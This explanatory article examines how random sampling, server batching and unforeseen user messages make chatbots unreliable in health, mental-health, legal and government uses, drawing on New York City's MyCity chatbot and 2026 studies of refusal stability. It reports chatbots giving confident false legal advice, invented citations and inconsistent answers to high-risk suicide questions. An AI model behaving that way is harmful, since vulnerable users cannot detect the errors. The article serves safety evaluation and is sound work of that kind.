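# Random Outputs and Unpredictable User Messages as Risks in Chatbots for Sensitive Uses

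## Two sources of unpredictability in chatbots for sensitive uses

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most recent chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text and write new text in response to whatever a user types. People use chatbots to ask about symptoms and medicines, to talk through depression or thoughts of suicide, and to find out what the law or a government agency requires of them.

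The organisation that offers such a chatbot to the public, its operator, does not know what users will write. It also does not know how the chatbot will reply, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. These two sources of unpredictability are separate, so eliminating one would still leave the other.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

Older chatbots have only one of these problems, unpredictable user messages. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, explains that these chatbots match a user's query to a reply that someone wrote and approved beforehand, and lead the user along fixed conversational paths. A clinic's scripted chatbot might hold 200 answers. A patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets gets whichever answer the matching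 rule selects, or a request to rephrase the question. The rule may select the wrong answer, but a pharmacist can read all 200 before the launch, and the chatbot cannot give patients any other answer.

A generative chatbot composes each reply as it goes instead of choosing from a stock of answers. The language model receives a prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. From the prompt, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then picks one token, usually by sampling, a random draw weighted by those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a marker that ends the reply, which nobody reads before the user does.

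The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text, so the model can produce a fluent, confident sentence that is false. Many operators therefore add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the operator's own documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its reply. This helps, but the search may miss the right page, and because the model is still writing new text, it may misstate a page that the search found. Stanley and Lettie add that the chance of finding all the most relevant documents falls as the collection grows.

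Users of scripted chatbots are as hard to predict as users of generative ones. When a user sends a message that nobody foresaw, a scripted chatbot returns an approved reply or none, while a generative chatbot returns a reply that nobody foresaw either.

Even a message the operator foresaw can get different replies, because chatbots can be non-deterministic, meaning that an identical prompt can produce different outputs. *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of FINOS's guidance on AI for financial firms, gives the example of a support assistant that gives one customer a definite answer to a billing query and another customer a vague or conflicting one. Much of this variation is harmless, since there are many good ways to explain how to renew a permit, for example. It becomes a safety matter when only some of the possible replies are acceptable.

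### What makes a use sensitive

A use is sensitive when a bad reply can do serious damage, the people asking may be vulnerable, and they often cannot tell that the reply is bad. A chatbot that suggests recipes rarely meets any of these conditions, and a cook can tell that a recipe is bad by tasting the food. Health advice, conversations with people at risk of suicide, legal advice and government advice can meet all three.

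Mental health is probably the clearest case. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared a briefing for its advisers on chatbots that offer therapy or diagnosis, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. The dangers it lists include invented facts, missing medical information, patients misinterpreting a reply, and symptoms getting worse as patients use the device. The FDA notes that adequate psychiatric treatment includes noticing early that a patient needs a higher level of care and intervening when there is a risk of self-harm. A chatbot can therefore fail even if every sentence of its reply is accurate and kind, because it can miss the one thing in the message that called for urgent help.

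Users also cannot rely on a regulator to have checked these products. By the time of the briefing, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Most commercial mental-health apps are released as wellness products that the agency has not reviewed, and it acknowledges that users may not know the difference.

Even legal professionals can miss bad chatbot replies. Stanley and Lettie collected 52 incidents from a public database of AI failures in which a chatbot's output had led or could lead to harm. In one, an attorney lost a job for citing legal sources that ChatGPT had made up. Attorneys are at least trained to look up cases, but a tenant who asks whether a landlord may change the locks probably lacks the training to check the answer.

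Another of the 52 involves Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's refund policy. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer should not have to know that some parts of a website are more accurate than others, and Air Canada had to refund the money in February 2024.

The categories also overlap in practice. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving "simple answers only from official government sources", and some of the questions people ask such a service are medical. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 medical questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found some of the answers right and some wrong.

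### How the two sources combine

A single formula joins what users write to what the model does with it. It needs two quantities for each prompt.

The failure probability of a prompt x, written q(x), is the chance that the prompt gets an unacceptable reply on a single try. For harmful replies, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all possible replies to the prompt that a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person or a program, and a stricter judge yields a higher number, so a failure probability always depends on the judge's standard of what is acceptable.

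The other quantity is how often the prompt occurs, as a share of all prompts in use. Call it p(x). Then

failure rate = Σ p(x) × q(x)

where Σ means: work out the product for every prompt that occurs, and add the results. The failure rate is the share of all replies in use that are unacceptable.

Suppose a chatbot receives one million messages. Nearly all are routine, and the model handles them very well, but one in a thousand is unusual in a way that it handles poorly.

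| Kind of message | Number | Failure probability | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 999,000 | 0.00001 | about 10 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.00006 (average) | about 60 |

A million messages of this mix would produce about 60 failures on average, though the actual number might well be 50 or 70. About 50 of the 60 would come from the unusual messages, which make up a thousandth of the traffic. Halving the failure probability of the routine messages would prevent about five failures, while halving it for the unusual ones would prevent 25.

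Almost no user faces the overall risk of one failure in about 16,700 messages. The risk is one in 100,000 for a routine message and one in 20 for an unusual one, which is 5,000 times as high. The unusual messages need not come from people in trouble, but in a sensitive use it would be unwise to assume that they don't, because a person in crisis may not write the way the operator's staff expected.

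The rate can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If a news story or a new group of users doubled the number of unusual messages to 2,000, the expected failures would rise from about 60 to about 110.

A chatbot can fail often even if its outputs are not random. When a scripted chatbot always returns the same reply to the same message, q(x) is either 0 or 1, because that reply is either acceptable or not. The failure rate is then the share of messages whose fixed reply is bad, which can be large. Making a language model perfectly repeatable would also make q(x) either 0 or 1 for every prompt. Prompts that had caused occasional failures would then cause them always or never, and the overall failure rate could rise or fall.

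Even if harmful replies are rare, a chatbot that handles enough queries will produce them regularly. Angell and colleagues describe a chatbot that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and so gives one harmful reply a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent.) In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may therefore look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous replies once it handles billions of requests.

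Before release, the operator knows neither p(x) nor q(x) well. Real users have not yet written anything, so the operator can only guess p(x). The operator also has to estimate q(x) separately for each prompt. Estimates for similar prompts help little, since Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

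The formula counts all failures equally, which is an important limitation for sensitive uses. A wrong fee for a street-vending permit has the same weight as a missed suicide warning. To account for this difference, an operator needs to use a separate rate for each kind of failure or weight failures by the harm they do.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a pilot of a generative chatbot on its MyCity Business website on October 16, 2023. The NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including how to comply with regulations and avoid fines (*Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). More than 19,000 people had queried it by September 2024, according to city testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

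Reporters tested the chatbot in March 2024. Their investigation, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, found replies stating that landlords need not accept tenants with housing vouchers, that a restaurant could refuse cash and that employers could take workers' tips. All three statements were wrong under the rules that applied in the city. A housing lawyer who tried the chatbot got a reply that locking out a tenant was legal. The page carried a small note about possible errors, but The Markup pointed out that an average user could not tell which replies were false.

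One reporter got the correct answer on housing vouchers, but when ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. If the chatbot had been right even half the time, ten wrong replies in a row would have had a chance of about one in a thousand, assuming that nothing else changed between tries. The chatbot was evidently very likely to get that question wrong. Random sampling might explain the single correct reply, but it does not explain why the wrong reply was the usual one.

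It is also uncertain whether sampling explains the variation. For The Markup's follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters twice entered a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, word for word, and both replies differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received. The reporters suspected that the city was altering the chatbot in the meantime. Their suspicion was reasonable because New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of changes to the chatbot's instructions and configuration in April 2024, followed by new underlying models in May and June.

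Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, came closest to giving an official explanation at a public hearing in September 2024. He said that the first version had run on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and that newer versions made better decisions about what to output. Staff had also looked up every time anyone had asked the chatbot one of the reported questions. Fraser said there were "very few" beyond the reported cases, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024).

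It is unclear from the transcript whether that meant few wrong replies (a low q(x)) or few people asking (a low p(x)). The ten wrong answers on vouchers make a low q(x) hard to believe for that question. Neither the testimony nor the compliance report identifies the cause of any wrong reply. The search step may have missed a page, the page may not have been in the collection, or the model may have misstated it. Finding out would require the logged prompts, the passages retrieved for each one, and the version of the model then in use.

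The city added stronger disclaimers telling users not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal or professional advice, and later appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the reply was yes. The city's small-business department counted only 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site in 2024, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, since people seldom complain about errors they cannot see.

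On January 28, 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, Vice reported in *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*. By February 4, the city had taken it down and left a notice on the page that the "beta test has ended", according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

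## Why the same message can get different replies

Random sampling may be one reason New York City's chatbot gave different replies to the same question. An operator can sometimes turn sampling off, but the replies may still differ because of how servers do arithmetic, or because the model or the text around the user's message has changed since the last try.

### How the software draws each token

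A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The higher the score, the likelier the token is to come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by the total for all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

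Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may lock them out over unpaid rent, and the first token of the reply can only be "No", with a score of 2, or "Yes", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so "No" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, which widens the gap.

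| Temperature | "No" (score 2) | "Yes" (score 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.73 gives "No" and any other number gives "Yes". The software adds the chosen token to the text, so the scores for the next token depend on it. After "Yes", the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the landlord is allowed to do it, so one random number at the start can turn the whole reply into bad legal advice.

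Small chances of picking a lower-scoring token also add up over a long reply. If the top-scoring token had a 99 percent probability at every step, a 200-token reply would have only a 13 percent chance of using the top-scoring token every time. Most of these differences would affect only the wording.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the highest-scoring token is the right one. If the two scores were swapped, the chatbot would begin with the wrong answer 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and every time at zero.

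Operators also have less control over temperature than they used to. One of OpenAI's older interfaces, documented in *Create chat completion*, lets developers choose any temperature from 0 to 2. But many recent models reason before they reply, writing out intermediate steps that the user may never see, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature. An operator using one of these models has to accept whatever sampling the company uses. The model also produces its reasoning token by token, so two runs can diverge before the first visible word.

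### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. In practice the same prompt often still produces different replies, although this method should always produce the same one and Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide from a company that sells language models, states that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

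The differences between replies begin with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1230 and rounds 1238 to 1240.

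Real computers keep more digits, but a language model's scores come from an enormous number of additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them in each order. He got 102 different sums, all of them tiny.

Differences this small rarely matter, because the top token usually leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the reply may differ too.

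The order of the additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, mostly on GPUs, which are chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. A large batch keeps every core busy, so one core can add up a whole row of numbers for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a row of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, give each group to a different core and then add the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

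Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes from one user's request to another's. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all services that run language models are non-deterministic.

Batches can affect the arithmetic in other ways too. GPUs run small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the serving software often chooses between kernels according to batch size, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. How much of a conversation the server has already processed and stored also matters, because that changes how the software groups the numbers.

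Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations a model needs to produce a reply usually don't depend on the order in which parallel cores finish, although that is a more common explanation for differing replies. Some GPU programs do add each core's result to a running total as soon as the core finishes, so the order of the additions varies from run to run. Models usually don't need this step because programmers have other methods that are about as fast. When Horace He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last digit every time. But the result for one row changed when he processed it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows instead of by itself.

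Each operation on the server is already repeatable, so cores finishing in random order are not the cause. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests. But users can't control what everyone else is sending, so from a user's point of view, replies to the same message vary. Servers that run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs have the same problem.

### How much replies vary at temperature zero

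Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", which is also true. Those 992 replies still matched at that point, but no version appeared more than 78 times, so most of the variation must have arisen later, at other near-ties. He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

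The experiment used one prompt, and any difference in wording counted, however trivial. Xin and colleagues tested whether the answer itself changed. They changed only the load on the server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5 percent.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching can also flip a safety decision, such as whether to refuse a request. The study ran harmful requests and ordinary questions through three small models at temperature zero and varied the batching. An automated scorer registered a change in 0.51 percent of the safety cases, but many of these were refusals worded differently. A reviewer checked 63 candidates by hand and found 17 real changes in behaviour, which puts the rate at about 0.16 percent.

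In a larger comparison of 15 models, the automated rate of flips between answering and refusing ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. Models flipped from answering to refusing 159 times and from refusing to answering 81 times. Safety decisions were no more fragile than answers to ordinary questions. Models whose wording changed more often also tended to flip more often.

The best evidence that batching causes these changes comes from a rerun of 55 cases that had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with the ordinary kernels of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar chose the 55 because they were known to be unstable, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how common such changes are. The 0.16 percent figure comes from test prompts, many of which were close to the line between answering and refusing,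 so it is not a failure rate for an operator's own users.

### What deterministic serving costs, and who offers it

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adjust how they divide the work to suit the current batch. In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. Improving one kernel cut the time to 42 seconds, still 62 percent longer than with ordinary vLLM.

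The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, built on this work. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, they reported that the two faster versions of their deterministic mode slowed processing by 34.35 percent on average, and by 25 to 45 percent for most workloads. In ordinary mode, 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every test produced only one. They called deterministic mode "significantly slower" and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

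Later measurements on larger systems showed much greater slowdowns. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubled the time per request on two mid-sized models, and Xin and colleagues found slowdowns that varied widely on models spread over four GPUs.

| Measurement | System | Cost of deterministic mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 1.6 times the total time |
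| LMSYS | SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 1.3 times the total time on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models | more than 2 times the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the latency per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same models, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times the latency per token |

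The figures are not directly comparable because the first two measure how long a fixed amount of work takes, while Xin and colleagues measured how long users wait for each token under different levels of traffic. For a chatbot with live users, the wait per token is probably more relevant.

A single user who needs repeatable replies can slow down the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56 percent. It suggests this may be why deterministic serving was still used mainly for debugging and verification in January 2026.

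The slowdown may soon stop being a serious objection. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues presented a method that keeps most of the fast kernels but fixes in advance the values that decide which kernel runs. It takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than ordinary serving. *BlockLock* instead fixes the size and layout of each batch, with an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 percent.

In late 2026, operators can get deterministic serving but have to turn it on. SGLang's *Deterministic inference* lists the mode as off by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version is still in beta and works on certain chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The developers have verified it for models including several from DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3 series. vLLM's version has also had bugs, and *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's account of a failing software test, describes a case where two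 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero should have matched but sometimes didn't, on an Nvidia chip that meets vLLM's stated requirements.

Much of the demand for this work comes from model training. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on its own replies. Rounding differences between the software that generates the replies and the software that trains the model can ruin the result. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch or eliminated it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model to help with debugging and keep training consistent, according to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026).

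Operators that buy access to a model through a company's API get a weaker promise of repeatable replies. A computer generates random draws from a formula with a starting number, called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the draws. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), saying it would make replies "(mostly) consistent". It now marks the setting as deprecated and warns that determinism is not guaranteed. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" for a fixed seed in *Content generation parameters*. Microsoft gives the same caveat in *Reproducible output* and adds that requests allowing longer replies are generally less deterministic. This makes sense because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens.

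A fixed seed repeats the random draws, but the token probabilities can still shift with the batch. Full repeatability above temperature zero therefore needs both a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS combined them by adding a random-looking number, calculated from the seed, to each token's score and then taking the token with the highest total. These numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with the same probability as in ordinary random sampling. An operator that wants full repeatability will probably have to run a model on its own servers.

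### Changes to the model and the prompt

None of this helps if the operator's supplier changes the model. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* acknowledges that the company sometimes has to change how its models are configured, and that replies may differ as a result. OpenAI attaches a code called the system fingerprint to each reply, and this code changes when the configuration does. The operator learns of a change only if its software records the code. Some of OpenAI's model names include a date, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. Others end in "latest" and refer to whichever version is current, so an operator that uses one of those names has agreed to updates in advance.

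Users may suspect a change without being able to prove it. For several weeks before April 2026, people complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic denied that any changes it had made were meant to free up computing power for other projects, but this left open whether it had made any. The complaints are weak evidence, since people who have heard that a model is declining will notice its mistakes more.

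An operator can also cause such a change by accident. Anthropic warns developers who switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 that the new model uses a higher reasoning effort by default. If they never set the effort level themselves, their requests still succeed, and the only signs of the change are different costs, speeds and results.

The prompt can also change while the user's message stays the same. If an agency edits its page on permit fees on Tuesday, a chatbot with a search step may give one answer on Monday and another on Wednesday, and the second may be the correct one. Replies can also change because the search ranks the same pages in a different order and leaves out the relevant one.

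Some chatbots also store facts about a user from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Someone who once mentioned kidney disease might then get a warning when asking about ibuprofen, while another person who types the same question does not. The difference is desirable in this case, but a tester with a new account sees replies that long-standing users may never get, and a wrong or outdated note can affect every later conversation.

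Strictly speaking, non-determinism means different replies to identical prompts, so it excludes differences caused by changes to the prompt. A user who sees only the message and the reply cannot tell the two apart, but an operator that has kept full logs can do so by running the logged prompt again.

### Whether determinism would solve the problem

If an operator did make its chatbot fully deterministic, its engineers could rerun the logged prompt after a complaint, see the same bad reply, change something and check that the change had worked. Testers would need to try each prompt only once. Two customers with identical prompts would get the same answer about their bills. If the New York chatbot had been deterministic, chance could not have explained why the replies the reporters got differed from the lawyer's.

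A deterministic chatbot gives the same reply every time it runs the same prompt, but operators mostly worry about prompts they have never run. A chatbot is predictable if someone who has seen its replies to some messages can tell how it will reply to the next one. A deterministic chatbot can still be very unpredictable, because it can answer two similar messages in opposite ways.

Suppose two tenants ask about being locked out in slightly different words. The chatbot scores "No" at 2.0 and "Yes" at 1.9 for the first tenant's message, and the reverse for the second. At temperature 1, the chance of "No" is 52 percent for the first tenant and 48 percent for the second, so each has a roughly even chance of getting a wrong answer. At temperature zero, the first tenant always gets "No" and the second always gets "Yes". Batch-invariant kernels would make both answers repeatable, but one of the tenants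 would still get the wrong answer every time.

Determinism would also make this problem harder to notice. Someone who tested only the first tenant's wording would see the right answer every time and couldn't tell how close the scores were. With random sampling, ten tries would almost certainly produce both answers.

It is unclear how often real chatbots behave like this. Xin and colleagues, LMSYS and Kadadekar checked whether a prompt gets the same result when it is run again, but did not compare the prompt with a reworded version. Angell and colleagues did find sensitivity to rewording, which suggests that the problem is real.

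A fixed seed does not prevent bad replies either. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 for every request unless the operator chooses another. Suppose 1,000 different prompts each have a 5 percent chance of failing under ordinary sampling. With a fixed seed, about 50 of them would still fail, and those 50 would fail every time. A user who opened a new conversation and asked again in the same words would get the same bad reply, whereas ordinary sampling could produce a good one.

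A guarantee that identical prompts get identical replies covers fewer conversations than it seems to, since two users who type the same message often send different prompts. The guarantee also lapses when the operator changes its equipment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that always gives the same result on one GPU may give a different result on another GPU model or after a software update.

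In SGLang, operators can vary the seed to sample different replies to the same prompt and still reproduce any reply by reusing its seed. A tester could run a question about self-harm under 200 seeds, count the unacceptable replies to estimate the failure probability, and then rerun the seeds that produced them to reproduce each failure exactly.

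## How often repeating a question changes a safety decision

Researchers can measure how often chance changes a safety decision by sending the same prompt many times and grading every reply. In tests published in 2026, small open models gave inconsistent decisions on about a quarter of harmful requests over 20 tries. For suicide-related questions, the result depends on how risky the question is and whether it is sent through a company's own app or through its API, which other companies use to build products.

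### Harmful requests to small open models

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models, which anyone can download and run, on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that researchers use to check whether models refuse. The requests had no added text designed to get round a model's safety training. Larsen sent each request to each model 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies in total. A judge model, a language model that grades the replies of another, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

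Larsen measured consistency with a Safety Stability Index, calculated separately for each prompt:

stability index = number of replies with the most common label / 20

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt whose 20 replies all have the same label has an index of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies have the same label.

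The flip rate is the share of prompts whose replies do not all have the same label. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer therefore counts as a flip, even though its index is 0.95.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
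| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column averages 24.9 percent. It is higher partly because it covers 20 tries instead of five, and each extra try is another chance for an exception. Depending on the model, between 6.7 and 12.0 percent of prompts were unstable by the 0.8 standard.

Raising the temperature made decisions less consistent, but it did not make full answers more common. They were rarest at temperature 1 (3.0 percent of replies), possibly because some of the text was too incoherent to be useful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a similar result for 90 safety prompts. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rates of three models barely changed, and a fourth model's rate fell from about 8 to 3 percent.

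### How much of the flip rate comes from the grading

Larsen found flip rates of 5 to 12 percent at temperature zero, far above the 0.16 percent that Kadadekar found after checking candidates by hand. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Larsen's rate also counts changes from a refusal to a partial answer. The average flip rate over 20 tries drops from 24.9 percent to 11.4 percent if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8 percent if they count as full answers.

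The judge was also inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, but the judge did not give all five the same label in nine of those cases. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero were therefore grading errors. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B found only one such case in 643.

Different judges disagreed more. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the same 35,005 replies, and they gave the same label to 89.1 percent. Much of that agreement came from obvious refusals, which made up most of the replies. Of the 2,915 replies that Claude labelled full answers, Llama labelled 940 as refusals. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32 percent with one judge and 27.3 percent with the other. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models they had both graded fell from 26.8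 to 17.5 percent. This filtering probably removed some real variation along with the errors, since borderline replies are the hardest to grade.

### How often a single try gives the usual verdict

Many safety tests run each prompt only once. Larsen checked how often a single try of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of all five tries at the same temperature. It matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero, 95.1 percent at 0.3, 92.8 percent at 0.7 and 90.3 percent at 1. Across all four temperatures, a single try matched the majority verdict of all 20 tries 92.5 percent of the time.

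These figures somewhat overstate how often a single try matches the majority, because that try is counted in the majority. For sensitive uses, the majority is also the wrong standard. If a model refuses a dangerous request 19 times out of 20, a single try will usually match the majority, but one user in 20 will still get the dangerous answer. An operator needs to know how often the rare reply occurs, which takes many more tries than finding the usual one.

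### Why the headline rate does not apply to suicide-related questions

Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that instability was concentrated in those about copyrighted material. Of these 112 requests, 89.3 percent were unstable, with an average index of 0.568. The unstable share was 22 percent for hacking and 20 percent for misinformation. Models may give inconsistent answers on copyright because it is unclear whether reproducing something like a song lyric does any harm.

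The 15 self-harm requests were the most stable group. None was unstable, and their average index was 0.990, so about three of 300 replies differed from the usual label. The headline rate of changed decisions, a quarter of all requests, therefore should not be applied to suicide-related questions.

These results also don't show that such decisions are always stable. Fifteen requests are too few to rule out unstable decisions on up to about 18 percent of such requests. The fifteen also came from collections of openly harmful requests, and Larsen found that decisions tended to be more stable for prompts with obviously alarming words and less stable for prompts of several sentences, though both correlations were weak. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the big commercial chatbots may behave differently.

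### Suicide-related questions in apps and through APIs

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots with 30 questions about suicide. For an earlier study, 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had rated how much harm a direct answer to each question might do, on a five-point scale from very low to very high risk. A question about which state has the highest suicide rate is very low risk, while one about how to make an attempt succeed is very high risk.

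In March 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each question 100 times through their public websites and another 100 times through an API, collecting 30,000 replies. Each time, they started a new conversation containing only that question. On the websites, a program typed the questions and copied the replies, with memory and personalisation switched off where possible. Through the API, the researchers added no instructions and set the temperature to 0.7 where possible.

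GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, classified each reply as direct or indirect. Direct replies gave specific information or guidance on the question asked. All other replies, including refusals and general safety messages, counted as indirect. The model's labels matched those of human graders on 289 of 300 replies overall, but on only 54 of 60 replies to high-risk questions.

| Risk level (number of questions) | Direct replies, API | Direct replies, app | Second try differs, API | Second try differs, app |
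| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low (4) | 100% | 99.1% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Low (5) | 99.96% | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Medium (10) | 87.3% | 70.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| High (5) | 80.1% | 48.4% | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Very high (6) | 24.8% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The last two columns give the average chance, calculated from the published counts, that two tries of the same question on the same chatbot lead to different decisions. If a question got k direct replies in 100 tries, the chance that two of those tries differ is 2 × k × (100 − k) / (100 × 99). This chance is zero when all 100 replies were of the same kind and about one in two when they were evenly split.

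Repeating a question changed the decision most often for high-risk questions, the second-highest risk level. In the apps, 18 of the 25 pairings of a high-risk question with a chatbot produced both direct and indirect replies. Two people who ask the same high-risk question in the same app have nearly a one-in-five chance of getting different decisions. Decisions varied less at either end of the scale because chatbots almost always answered the harmless questions and their apps usually declined the most dangerous ones.

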